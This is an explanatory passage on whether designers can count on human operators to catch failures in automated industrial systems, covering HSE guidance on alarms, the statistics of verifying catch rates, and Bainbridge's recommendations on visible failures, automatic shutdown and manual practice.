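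Designers can keep an operator without counting on them in a safety calculation, but if they do count on the operator, they need evidence. For alarms that a plant relies on for safety, HSE lists a requirement that the operator's claimed performance "should be stated and verified". HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm and the operator's response as reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims a larger reduction must meet the standards for a safety instrumented system, an engineered safeguard with its own reliability requirements.

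A company also has to check that the alarm does not depend on the equipment that failed. In a worked example, Beedle (2020) considered two causes of excess pressure in a vessel. He assumed a one-in-ten chance that the operator would fail to respond, but only for the cause that left the alarm independent. If one fault both creates the danger and silences the alarm, the failure is silent and HSE's typical figure for the operator no longer applies.

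Measuring a catch rate takes a long time when failures are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators catch at least 90 per cent of failures, a company would need to see them catch 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ is about 0.05). If the machine fails once in 100,000 hours, 29 failures would take about 2.9 million hours of monitoring. A simulator can produce failures much faster, but operators who expect failures are likely to catch more of them. For the rarest failures, a company may have no good evidence of any catch rate and should then claim no credit for the operators.

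### Designing for the person who is there

More time improves the chance that an operator who notices a failure can correct it. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool based on how soon an operator must respond, how long they need to decide and how long the corrective action takes. Designers can use such estimates to set an alarm early enough. They can also make failures easier to see. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. A car that steers against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre, for example, may seem normal until it can no longer hold its lane. She recommended that automation also monitor for unusual changes and fail obviously.

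Bainbridge thought a machine should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. If the machine reaches a safe state in 90 per cent of failures and a person catches half of the rest, only 5 per cent go uncaught. Automatic shutdown works less well for an aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, and it does not work for failures the machine does not recognise.

Designers can also give the operator real work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Manual control maintains their skills and knowledge of the process, but the company gives up the advantages of automation during that period. Some operators may want the work. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.
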